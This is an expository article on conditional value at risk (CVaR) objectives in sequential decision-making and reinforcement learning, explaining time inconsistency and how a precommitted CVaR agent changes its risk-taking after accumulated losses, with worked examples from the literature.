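# Time-inconsistent CVaR objectives and risk-taking after accumulated losses

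## CVaR, risk over many steps, and time consistency

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures risk as the average result across the worst share of possible outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or tail value at risk. Researchers now also use it in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards and penalties. Rigter (2023) says in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that CVaR is the most used risk measure in recent work on planning and reinforcement learning, and that central banks recommend it for assessing financial risk.

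CVaR raises few difficulties for a single bet, but they arise over a series of decisions because the agent (the program, robot or investor that decides) learns how things are going while it still has choices left. An agent that set out to protect itself against its worst outcomes may find that it is already in one of them. How it treats risk from then on depends on seemingly minor details of the objective.

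The usual model of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and collects a reward, which may be negative. The environment then moves, partly at random, to a new state. One complete run is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return, so higher is better. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation. Because of the randomness, each policy produces a probability distribution of returns, and ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by the mean of that distribution. The mean is sometimes the wrong criterion. In Rigter's example, an aggressive medical treatment works best for most patients but harms a minority, and one might well prefer a milder treatment with slightly worse results for the majority.

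### VaR and CVaR

For a level α between 0 and 1, the value at risk (VaR) is the smallest return z such that the chance of a return at or below z is at least α. VaR is the upper edge of the worst α share of outcomes, and CVaR at level α is the average return within that share.

Suppose a policy returns −10 with probability 10%, 0 with probability 20%, 5 with probability 40% and 10 with probability 30%. Take α = 0.2. The chance of ending at −10 or below is 10%, and the chance of ending at 0 or below is 30%, so the 20% mark falls at 0 and VaR is 0. The worst fifth of outcomes consists of all the cases at −10 (10 percentage points) and half the cases at 0 (another 10), and their average is −5. That is the CVaR. Other levels give:

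| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case. Many papers use costs instead of returns, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail, and a level of 0.9 in those papers usually corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

Taking only half of the cases at 0 affects the result. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR would give −10, and averaging everything at or below VaR would give about −3.3. For smooth distributions, the three methods give the same result. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of expected shortfall*, compared several such definitions and found that, when the distribution has jumps, a careless one can leave the measure without the properties people want from it.

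Those good properties are one of two reasons for CVaR's popularity. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four requirements for a sensible measure of risk and called the measures that meet them coherent. For returns, three of them are that a position that does at least as well as another in every case must score at least as high, that doubling all the stakes must double the score, and that a combination of two positions must score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores, so that diversifying is never penalized. VaR fails the last of these. It can also stay the same when the worst cases get worse. If the −10 in the example becomes −100, VaR at α = 0.2 stays at 0 while CVaR falls to −50.

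The remaining requirement is translation invariance. Adding a sure amount to every outcome must shift the score by exactly that amount:

CVaR(return + c) = CVaR(return) + c

Adding 3 to each return in the example raises CVaR at α = 0.2 from −5 to −2. Two options therefore keep their ranking when the same sure gain or loss is added to both. Rewards already collected are a sure amount of this kind.

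CVaR is also practical to optimise. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* presented a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time, by treating the loss threshold where the tail begins as another variable to choose.

### What counts as risk-seeking

Rigter describes risk-averse behaviour simply as avoiding risks. That is good enough for most purposes, but classifying an agent that has lost heavily requires a stricter test. The test is how the agent responds to extra spread in outcomes when the mean stays the same. Given a choice between a sure 0 and a coin flip between −10 and +10, a risk-averse agent prefers the sure 0, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the coin flip. From here on, "risk-seeking" has this meaning.

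A bold bet alone is not evidence that an agent seeks risk. If a fair coin flip pays −10 or +12, its mean is +1, and a risk-neutral agent takes it. The agent would also take the bet with both payoffs multiplied by a thousand. This can look reckless, but an observer who knows only that the agent gambled cannot tell what its attitude to risk is.

By this test, CVaR at any level below 1 is risk-averse, but only toward spread in the tail. In the earlier example at α = 0.2, splitting the outcome 0 into equally likely outcomes of −5 and +5 leaves the mean unchanged but lowers CVaR from −5 to −7.5. Splitting the outcome 10 into 5 and 15 instead leaves CVaR at −5. Because extra spread never raises CVaR, applying CVaR once to a complete distribution of returns never rewards risk for its own sake, and any real risk-seeking in a CVaR agent must have another source.

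### What the measure applies to, and when

Using CVaR over several steps requires two choices that a single bet does not. The first is whether to apply it to the return of the whole episode, the return still to come, or the value of the next step. The second is whether the agent applies it once at the start or again at every step.

CVaR of the whole return and CVaR applied one step at a time can differ even when there are no decisions to make. Rigter describes a process with two random transitions, each equally likely to go either of two ways, which gives four equally likely endings. The two worst endings have returns of −4 and −2. At α = 0.5, CVaR of the whole return is the average over the worst half of runs, which is −3. Applying CVaR one step at a time at the same α means assuming the worse outcome at both transitions, which gives −4.

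In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) compare the three kinds of agent that result from these choices.

The precommitted agent chooses, at the start, the policy with the best CVaR for the return of the whole episode. It then follows that policy to the end, whatever happens along the way.

The re-evaluating agent computes the CVaR of the remaining return at every step, always at the same α, and takes the action with the best result. Gagne and Dayan call this "fixed" CVaR because α never changes. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) write that practitioners commonly apply a single risk measure to the remaining total.

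The nested agent works backwards from the last step, applying CVaR at each step to the CVaR value of the next. Its caution at each step adds to its caution at later steps, and it never directly assesses the distribution of total returns.

All three maximise the mean at α = 1 and guard against the worst case as α approaches 0, so Gagne and Dayan find no difference between them at those extremes. The three can disagree at any α in between.

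### Time consistency of evaluations and of choices

The literature uses "time consistency" for two properties, one concerning how an agent evaluates prospects and the other concerning how it acts. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) defines the term both ways in a single section.

Evaluations are time-consistent if a prospect that is riskier than another in every state that could arise tomorrow is also riskier today. That sounds too obvious to fail, yet CVaR violates it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give a numerical case at α = 0.01. Tomorrow the world will be in an up state or a down state, with equal chances, and the day after that a position pays out:

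| State tomorrow | Pays 10 | Pays 2.5 | Pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 97.4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| down | 99.1% | none | 0.9% |

In the up state, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of 0.6 percentage points of zeros and 0.4 percentage points of 2.5, which average 1. In the down state, it consists of 0.9 percentage points of zeros and 0.1 percentage points of 10, which also average 1. The position's CVaR will therefore be 1 tomorrow in either state, but it is only 0.625 today. As a result, the position ranks below a sure payment of 0.9 today, even though it is certain to rank above that payment tomorrow.

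This happens because today's worst 1% can include more outcomes from one state than from the other. Tomorrow, in the down state, the worst 1% will include a few payouts of 10 because the lower payouts there make up less than 1%. Today, those 10s fall outside the tail because some payouts of 2.5 from the up state take their place. CVaR at a fixed level measures the worst share of the outcomes that are still possible, and which outcomes belong to that share changes as the possibilities narrow.

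An agent's choices are time-consistent if it later carries out the plan it makes now. Gagne and Dayan show how CVaR can violate this with a small decision tree and α = 0.1. The agent's first move leads to a return of 2 with probability 90% and to a second decision with probability 10%. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. Evaluated from the start, planning to take the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0. If the agent plans to gamble, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of a 1% chance of −2 and a 9% chance of 1, which averages 0.7, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent re-evaluates at the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble is just the −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work through the same problem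 using costs instead of returns and find the same reversal.

The best-known source of such reversals is impatience. Under hyperbolic discounting, people resolve to wait for a larger reward but give in when a smaller one is close. The agent in the decision tree instead changes its mind only because an unlucky branch, which it knew about from the start, has come up. Its α has not changed, and it has learned nothing unexpected about the gamble. By its original standard, the reversal leaves it worse off, with a CVaR of 0 when 0.7 was available. Iancu and colleagues add that inconsistent objectives tie together decisions made at different times, so dynamic programming, the standard method of solving the last step first and working back, no longer applies in its usual form.

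Inconsistent evaluations cause the re-evaluating agent's inconsistent choices, but either kind of inconsistency can occur without the other.

An agent can stick to its plan even when its evaluations conflict. The precommitted agent gambles at the second decision because it planned to, although CVaR recomputed at that point would favour the sure 0. Whether the agent counts as consistent depends on whether it is judged by its original objective, under which the gamble is still right, or by the recomputed CVaR. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) mentions an investor who can only buy and hold, whose decision counts as time-consistent because nothing else is possible afterwards. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) usefully distinguishes consistency of evaluations, which is a property of a system of preferences, from consistency of choices, which is a property of a policy relative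 to such a system.

Conversely, an agent with consistent evaluations can still drop an optimal plan if another plan ties with it. Suppose the lucky branch of the decision tree instead offers a choice between 2 and 3. For the nested agent at α = 0.1, the value at the start depends only on the unlucky branch, so planning to pick 2 ties with planning to pick 3. Once it reaches the lucky branch, it picks 3. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) state in *Risk averse stochastic programming* that, in general, consistent evaluations guarantee that an optimal plan remains optimal if it is the only one, and a stricter form of consistency guarantees this for every optimal plan. This kind of departure is harmless, because the agent abandons its plan only for one that is at least as good by its original standard.

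The re-evaluating agent's problem extends beyond the one decision tree. Pichler and colleagues cite a result that if an agent reapplies the same coherent risk measure at each step, and that measure depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, its evaluations are consistent over time only when the measure is the mean or the worst case. This rules out CVaR at any level strictly between 0 and 1. A designer who wants something between those extremes can bind the agent to its first plan, accept that it will change its plan, or switch to a nested objective, which scores prospects differently from the start.

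In the decision tree, the second decision comes up only after bad luck. The precommitted agent then gambles, while the re-evaluating and nested agents take the sure 0, even though all three use CVaR at the same level. Because the tree has only one unlucky branch and no accumulated losses, it doesn't show how far the gambling goes as losses mount, or whether it ever becomes gambling for resurrection, where an agent takes bad bets because only a large win would restore its position.

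## How a static CVaR objective carries past losses forward

Adding the same sure amount to two options never changes which one CVaR ranks higher, so an agent that computes CVaR afresh can ignore its past gains and losses. The precommitted agent can't, because it is following a plan it chose when those gains and losses were still uncertain, and the plan may call for different behaviour depending on how they turned out. The agent needs to remember only one number about them, and that number determines how it treats risk.

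### The threshold and the needed return

Rockafellar and Uryasev's technique, which treats the edge of the tail as a variable, rests on a formula. For a return Z it reads:

CVaR(Z) = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺] / α }

Here b is a candidate threshold, E stands for the mean, and (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b by one unit adds 1 to the first term. It also adds one unit of shortfall to every outcome below b, which lowers the total by the chance of ending below b, divided by α. Raising b therefore increases the total until that chance reaches α, and that value of b is VaR. In the earlier example with returns of −10, 0, 5 and 10, VaR at α = 0.2 is 0. The mean shortfall below 0 is 10% of 10, or 1, so CVaR is 0 − 1/0.2 = −5.

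An agent that maximises static CVaR must choose both a policy and b, and can do so in either order. It can fix b, find the policy that minimises the expected amount by which the return falls below b, and then search for the b that gives the best overall result. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, used this approach to turn the static CVaR problem into an ordinary decision process. They work with costs, so their signs are reversed here.

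Once the agent has settled on the best b, α drops out of the problem. Adding b and dividing by α affect every policy alike, so all that remains is to minimise the expected shortfall. Suppose the first step brings a reward r. Let γ be the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay, and let Z′ be the return still to come. Then Z = r + γZ′, and

(b − Z)⁺ = γ (b′ − Z′)⁺, where b′ = (b − r)/γ

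The γ in front is the same for every policy, so from the second step on the agent faces the same kind of problem as before, with b′ in place of b. Here b′ is the needed return, which is what the agent must still earn to end up outside its original worst α share of outcomes. Without discounting, it is the starting threshold minus the reward collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott prove that an agent can act optimally using only the current state and the needed return.

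Researchers still build on this construction. The learning algorithm in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) acts in the original environment and tracks the needed return as one extra number, which can become negative once the agent has earned more than its threshold. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same number for agents that learn from people's judgements. It also points out that such an agent gains nothing by randomising. With the threshold fixed, the expected shortfall of a mixture of actions lies between the lowest and highest shortfalls of those actions, so at least one of them is as good as the mixture.

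### Ahead, near the threshold, and out of reach

Minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the mean of min(Z′, b′). Each unit of return counts in full up to the needed return b′, and any surplus adds nothing. All of the agent's risk aversion comes from the bend at b′, so the agent is risk-averse only when its possible returns lie on both sides of b′.

Suppose the last choice of an episode is between a sure 0 and one of three coin flips. The table gives the expected shortfall of each option, so lower is better.

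| Needed return | Sure 0 | −10 or +10 | −10 or +12 | −10 or +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 21 |

In the top row, the agent can lose 20 without falling below the threshold, and no flip loses more than 10, so it is indifferent between all four options, including the flip with a negative mean. At a needed return of 0 or 5, it turns down every flip, even the favourable one. At 20, no option can reach the threshold, so the expected shortfall is 20 minus the option's mean. The agent is then risk-neutral, so it takes the favourable flip and refuses the unfavourable one.

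Bäuerle and Ott prove the general version. In returns, their result is that the smallest achievable expected shortfall is zero when the needed return is low enough, and that it rises one for one with the needed return once that exceeds anything the agent can still earn. In the second case every outcome falls short, so the shortfall has no bend left in it:

E[(b′ − Z′)⁺] = b′ − E[Z′]

Minimising the left side means maximising the mean of Z′.

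*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result in a form closer to working software. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, the return still to come lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and +r_max/(1 − γ). The paper rewrites the agent's value function so that it stops changing once the needed return leaves that range. When the needed return is above the upper limit, the rewritten value is the highest mean return the agent can get, as for an ordinary risk-neutral agent. The paper's algorithms solve for every needed return in a single run, which also gives the optimal policy for every starting α. A single solution therefore includes cautious, risk-neutral and indifferent behaviour, and the agent moves between them during an episode as its needed return changes.

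An agent that is behind is not necessarily risk-neutral. When it needs a return of 5, the sure 0 leaves it short, but it still refuses the flip between −10 and +12 because most of the +12 would be surplus. It accepts the flip only when the needed return exceeds 10, and it values the flip at its full mean only when the needed return is at least 12.

None of this involves a taste for risk, because extra spread in the final return never reduces the expected shortfall, however much the agent has lost. Extra spread in winnings partway through an episode can reduce it if the agent still has choices to make. The next section discusses whether risk-neutral behaviour after losses should be called gambling.

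### Discounting magnifies a lead or a shortfall

The update b′ = (b − r)/γ divides by γ at every step, so with γ below 1 the needed return drifts away from zero even when nothing happens. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, follow the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the agent's stock. Written out from the start of the episode, their recursion gives the needed return after t steps as

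(b − discounted reward so far) / γᵗ

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that the return still to come lies between −10 and 10. An agent with a needed return of 5 receives zero reward for seven steps. Its needed return is now 5/0.9⁷, or about 10.5, which it cannot reach, so it has become risk-neutral. Another agent starts with a needed return of −5 and also receives zero reward for seven steps. Its needed return is now about −10.5, and no sequence of future rewards can leave it with less than that.

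This happens because late rewards hardly count in the original total. After seven steps, the remaining rewards can change that total by at most about 4.8 in either direction, too little to close a gap of 5 or use up a lead of 5. In an endless episode with discounting, the return still needed to reach the threshold always ends up outside the range where risk aversion applies, unless the total comes out exactly at the threshold. That exception is not as rare as it sounds, because a careful agent often aims for the threshold. On other runs, early luck eventually fixes the agent's attitude to risk permanently.

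### The same behaviour as a changing α

Many papers describe the precommitted agent without a threshold, by letting α change. After each event, some share of what can still happen belongs to the tail as it looked at the start, and this share becomes the agent's new level. The theorem behind this account, as Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, state it, is:

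CVaR of the return at α = min over ξ of the sum, over next states s′, of P(s′) × ξ(s′) × CVaR at level α·ξ(s′)

P(s′) is the probability of the next state. The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α, and their probability-weighted average is 1, so the new levels average to the old α. If the level rises after bad luck, it must fall after good luck. The theorem is exact for a given policy, but algorithms that use changing levels to search for the best policy can go wrong, as a later section explains.

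In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage tree, where the precommitted agent gambles after a setback, the risk level changes as much as it can. The setback has a probability of 10%, so at α = 0.1 the outcomes that follow it are exactly the worst tenth. After the setback, the agent's level rises from 0.1 to 1, where CVaR is the mean. The agent therefore prefers the gamble (a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2), whose mean is 0.7, to a sure 0. If the setback doesn't occur, the level falls to 0.

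The threshold leads to the same choice. Under the plan to gamble, VaR is 1, and since the agent has collected nothing when the setback comes, it still needs a return of 1. The sure 0 falls short by 1. The gamble falls short only if it pays −2. The shortfall is then 3, which makes it 0.3 on average. Neither option can pay more than the needed return, so the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral.

How much risk the agent accepts after a setback depends on how unlikely the setback was. If its probability were 20% instead of 10%, only half of that branch would fit into the worst tenth, so the level would rise to 0.5. The worst half of the gamble averages 0.4, so the agent would still take it. With a setback probability of 50%, the level would be 0.2 and the worst fifth of the gamble would average −0.5, so the agent would take the sure 0. The agent's choice switches at a setback probability of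 one third. Two precommitted agents with the same α and the same options can therefore choose differently just because one had a less likely setback.

Gagne and Dayan also simulated a grid in which an agent can leave on the right for a reward of 3, leave on the left for −2, or slip downwards until it falls into a lava pit for −15. Moving right is twice as likely to cause a slip as moving left. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row beside the lava, whereas an agent that started in the bottom row with the same α would head left and quit. The difference arises because the precommitted agent's threshold, VaR, is 3 as long as the plan made in the top row reaches the right exit in more than 82% of runs. No return can exceed 3, so the agent maximises the mean in every square.

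Good luck lowers the level. In a second grid from Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), the precommitted agent takes a fairly risky route past a lava pit at first and keeps further away from it later. Gagne and Dayan call this the inverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risk with money they have just won.

They also describe a simpler case with no decisions, in which a run has a 5% chance of ending at each step before it reaches its only reward. At α = 0.3, the tail is the worst 30% of outcomes, and runs that end at the first step make up 5 percentage points of it. For a run that survives that step, the tail is the other 25 points out of the remaining 95, so the level falls to about 0.26. After another step it is about 0.22. As the level falls, the agent exaggerates the danger more. It values its prospects as if the chance of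 ending at the next step were 5%/0.3, or about 17%, at first, and about 22% two steps later, although the true chance stays at 5%.

The pattern can reverse the usual ranking, in which the nested agent is more cautious than the precommitted agent. In the balloon task, a standard psychological test, each pump may either earn a reward or burst the balloon. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, a summary of simulations from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, reports that the precommitted agent is more cautious in this task. As long as a trial continues, every pump has succeeded, so the precommitted agent's level has only fallen.

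A falling level is compatible with the indifference of an agent that is far ahead. After a modest win, the agent still has something to protect, because a small share of later outcomes are bad enough to put it in the tail. After a large enough win, none are. The level is then 0, which on its own would mean guarding against the worst case, but the weight on that branch is also 0, so nothing the agent does there affects the original CVaR unless it makes ending up in the tail possible again.

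### A gambler with five rounds to play

Bäuerle and Ott's own illustration is a casino game. A gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five rounds, betting any whole amount up to the current capital at even money, with an 80% chance of winning each round. The odds are so good that a gambler who cares only about the mean should stake everything every time. For each of twelve levels, Bäuerle and Ott worked out the optimal policy and simulated it 100,000 times. Four of those policies, each scored at all four levels, gave these averages for final capital in the worst α share of runs:

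| Policy optimal for | α = 0.877 | α = 0.508 | α = 0.1855 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.877 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.508 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.1855 | 8.47 | 8.09 | 6.50 | 0.08 |
| α = 0.025 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At α = 0.025 (τ = 0.975 in the paper's notation), the gambler never bets and keeps the 5. At α = 0.877 (τ = 0.123), it stakes everything in every round and ends with either 160 or nothing. The chance of five wins in a row is about 33%, so about 67% of runs end at zero and the 87.7% quantile is 160. Because this threshold is also the most the gambler can have, the gambler is risk-neutral from the first round, before any losses, even though α is below 1.

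The table doesn't show how bets depend on earlier losses, but we can work this out by hand for the last round. Suppose the threshold is a final capital of 8.

| Capital before the last round | Best bet |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |

The gambler bets exactly the amount it lacks, because a larger bet would increase the possible loss, and winning it would add only useless surplus. When it lacks at least as much as it has, it bets everything. For instance, if it has 5 and lacks 3, betting 3 gives an expected shortfall of 1.2, compared with 1.6 for betting all 5 and 3 for not betting.

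The agent is taking favourable bets, though to someone watching it would look like a gambler chasing losses, because its stake rises from a seventh of its capital to all of it as the capital shrinks from 7 to 4. Static CVaR makes an agent with losses willing to take favourable bets that it would otherwise have refused. In this example, it gives the agent no reason to take unfavourable ones. If the chance of winning each round were below half, an agent short of the threshold would do best to bet nothing, no matter how far behind it was or how many rounds remained.

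### Indifference when ahead, and a remedy

With a capital of 10 and a threshold of 8, the gambler is indifferent between betting 0, 1 and 2, and would be even if the odds were terrible. Static CVaR does not settle such choices, and it counts some wasteful policies as optimal. In one of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, an agent that takes the better first action has an even chance of a penalty of 1 at the next step, which discounting reduces to 0.4. If it avoids the penalty, it chooses between a final reward of 0 and one of −0.5. CVaR here averages only the worst half of outcomes, which are the penalised ones, so its value at the start is −0.4 whichever reward the agent picks, and a policy that picks −0.5 is still optimal.

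Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy for this problem in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*. The leading planning method at the time tracked the changing level and, when it reached 0, guarded against the worst possible outcome. This breaks the tie between policies with the same CVaR, but it is needlessly cautious. Rigter and colleagues instead choose the policy with the highest mean among all those with the best CVaR.

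The planner proposed by Rigter and colleagues follows the CVaR-optimal policy until chance outcomes have been good enough to guarantee a total reward of at least VaR. From then on, it considers only actions that preserve this guarantee. For each of these, the reward so far plus the worst-case reward from the action onward, under the most cautious policy, is at least VaR. Among these actions, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Rigter and colleagues prove that the switch leaves CVaR unchanged, because it affects only outcomes that stay at or above VaR.

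They tested this in four settings. In an inventory problem, where a shop decides how much stock to buy while demand is uncertain, the average profits at α = 0.02 were:

| Planner | Worst 2% of runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best CVaR, then best worst case | 13.5 | 113.8 |
| Best CVaR, then highest mean | 13.1 | 149.6 |
| Highest mean only | −16.4 | 164.4 |

The gap between 13.5 and 13.1 is within the sampling error, so the higher mean came with no measurable worsening of the tail. The remedy recovered about 70% of the profit lost to the cautious tie-break.

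Rigter and colleagues also used a version of the casino game with ten rounds and a small chance of a jackpot. At α = 0.2, both CVaR planners averaged about 8 in their worst fifth of runs, but the remedy raised average final money from about 17 to about 24. After a jackpot, a run was usually no longer at risk of finishing below the threshold. The cautious planner then stopped betting, while the one with the remedy bet aggressively.

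This makes it harder to infer an agent's position from its bets. With the remedy, an agent bets boldly when it is too far ahead to fall below its threshold or too far behind to reach it, and cautiously in between. Without the remedy, its behaviour when ahead depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

### Holding the threshold fixed instead of α

Bäuerle and Ott respond to the criticism that static CVaR is time-inconsistent by restating the agent's preference. Choosing α at the start amounts to choosing a threshold b, so the agent can instead express its risk aversion directly through b and minimize the expected shortfall below it. After each step, the return still needed to reach b becomes the new threshold, and the rest of the original policy is still optimal for the updated problem. In the two-stage tree, with a threshold of 1, the gamble has the smaller expected shortfall both before and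 after the setback, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

The reply also meets a stricter standard, which Bäuerle and Ott attribute to the mathematician Alexander Shapiro: an agent's decisions should not depend on events that it knows can no longer happen. An agent with a fixed α violates this standard. After the setback, it gambles if the setback had a probability of 10% but takes the sure 0 if the probability was 50%, although the lucky branch can no longer happen in either case. If b is fixed instead, the agent needs to know only its state and its needed return.

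This defence is sound, but it changes what the designer specifies. A level such as 5% means the same thing in any task, whereas a threshold is an amount of reward, so its effect depends on the returns available. An agent with a threshold of 100 is risk-neutral from the start if the best possible return is 90, and indifferent to everything if the worst possible return is 110. Bäuerle and Ott present the fixed threshold as an approximation, and they need further assumptions to find an α for which the resulting policy is also optimal for CVaR. The defence does show that the precommitted agent's risk-taking after losses is consistent with its preferences. To keep avoiding shortfall below a fixed amount, the agent has to keep counting its losses. An agent that instead holds α fixed and recalculates has to set a new threshold at every step, and may abandon its plan as a result.

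## When losses lead to real risk-seeking

A precommitted agent that has fallen far enough behind accepts bets that it would have refused at the start. This is gambling for resurrection if the bets lose money on average, like those that failing banks and gamblers chasing their losses are known for taking. A static CVaR objective doesn't normally lead to such bets, but there is one exception, and fairly small changes to the objective or the environment also make them attractive.

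### Losses remove risk aversion but do not reverse it

Once the threshold is fixed, the agent minimises the expected shortfall below it. Shortfall is a convex function of the final return, so replacing a return of x with equal chances of x − d and x + d never lowers the expected shortfall. Any widening of a distribution that preserves its mean can be built from such splits, so the agent never prefers the wider of two final distributions with equal means. This holds for any return the agent still needs to reach the threshold, so no amount of loss can make it prefer a wider spread with the same mean. At its last decision, it never strictly prefers a fair bet to a sure 0, and it takes a bet with a negative mean only if it is so far ahead that even the worst outcome would leave no shortfall.

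Its behaviour can still change sharply. Suppose a bet pays 1 with probability 99% and −90 with probability 1%, for a mean of +0.09. An agent exactly at its threshold refuses, because the bet has an expected shortfall of 0.9 and doing nothing has none. An agent that needs 1 more accepts, because the bet's expected shortfall is 0.91 and doing nothing leaves it short by 1. Being behind by 1 is enough to make the agent accept a 1% chance of losing 90, and the positive mean is little reassurance to the people who deployed it if that loss would ruin them.

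But the agent still counts every unit of that loss. If the possible loss grows from 90 to 100, the bet's mean falls to −0.01, and an agent that is behind refuses it, however far behind it is. Gambling for resurrection usually refers to bets that are very risky, bad on average, or both. Static CVaR can lead an agent to take very risky bets after losses, but something else is needed to make bets that are bad on average attractive.

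### A coin toss worth taking

The argument above concerns final returns. An agent that still has choices to make can benefit from extra spread in its winnings along the way. For example, suppose α = 0.4. Half the time, the agent receives 2.5 and has nothing to decide. The other half, it chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. Before choosing, it may toss a fair coin to win or lose 0.5.

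| Plan for the second case | Worst 40% of outcomes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| No toss, sure 2 | 40% at 2 | 2 |
| No toss, gamble | 10% at 0, 30% at 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Toss, then sure 2 | 25% at 1.5, 15% at 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Toss, then gamble | 5% at −0.5, 5% at 0.5, 30% at 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Toss, gamble after a win, sure 2 after a loss | 5% at 0.5, 25% at 1.5, 10% at 2.5 | 1.625 |
| Toss, sure 2 after a win, gamble after a loss | 5% at −0.5, 35% at 2.5 | 2.125 |

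The best plan is to toss the coin, then play safe after a win and gamble after a loss. The toss has a mean of zero and only adds spread, yet it raises CVaR from 2 to 2.125.

The toss helps because the later options come in fixed sizes that don't match what the agent needs. The threshold under the best plan is 2.5. Without the toss, the sure 2 falls 0.5 short of that, and a winning gamble overshoots it by 0.5. If the agent wins the toss, it has 0.5, and the sure 2 takes it to exactly 2.5. If it loses, it has −0.5, and a winning gamble takes it to 2.5. The agent therefore ends on the threshold in 95% of runs. Choosing between the two options with a coin that has no money at stake would give a CVaR of 1.875, so the benefit comes from the money and not from acting at random.

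If the agent could take half of the gamble and half of the sure 2, it wouldn't need the coin. That mixture pays 2.5 with probability 80% and 1 with probability 20%, and its CVaR is also 2.125. A fair toss beforehand never helps an agent that can divide its later bets as finely as it likes, because the agent can choose a bet of the right size instead.

This explains why the effect appears only near the threshold. The next table gives the lowest expected shortfall the agent can reach in the second case for different required returns.

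| Needed return | Without the toss | With the toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The toss helps at 2.5, where the agent is about to switch from the safe option to the gamble. It hurts at 2 and at 3, where one of the options already suits the agent. By 4, no outcome reaches the threshold, so the agent is risk-neutral and the toss makes no difference. A preference for spread that comes from later options that suit the agent poorly therefore fades as losses grow, the opposite of the pattern expected from gambling for resurrection.

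The agent will accept the toss even if its mean is slightly negative. If the possible gain is 0.5 and the possible loss is 0.6, the mean is −0.05, but the same plan still gives a CVaR of 2.0625, which is better than 2. The plan breaks even when the possible loss is 0.7. So a static CVaR agent can accept an unfavorable bet, but in this example only a slightly unfavorable one, and only because it leads to a better choice later.

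This can also happen without CVaR. Suppose a person with a capital of 12 judges outcomes by the logarithm of final capital, a standard model of risk aversion. This person is indifferent to an even chance of +6 or −4, because 18 × 8 = 12 × 12. A fair toss for 0.5 beforehand makes the situation slightly better, equivalent to holding about 12.009, because the person would take the bet with 12.5 but decline it with 11.5. The same can happen to any risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility, if its choice between later options depends on how much it already has. Exponential utility is an exception because past gains and losses never affect such choices.

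The casino game of Bäuerle and Ott has the same feature, because its gambler can bet only whole amounts. The best achievable objective is not a convex function of the threshold. Bäuerle and Ott discuss how this makes the best threshold harder to compute. It also means that a fair toss before the first round would help the gambler at some thresholds.

### Loss floors

An agent deep in losses will keep taking bad bets only if something shields it from the further losses they may bring, or if the chance of a big enough win counts for more than the size of those losses. The next table scores the same three options in different ways for an agent that needs 10 more.

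| How the agent scores options | Sure 0 | 50% chance of +10, otherwise −10 | 40% chance of +10, otherwise −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall (lower is better) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Expected shortfall, ignoring losses beyond 2 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Chance of reaching the threshold (higher is better) | 0% | 50% | 40% |

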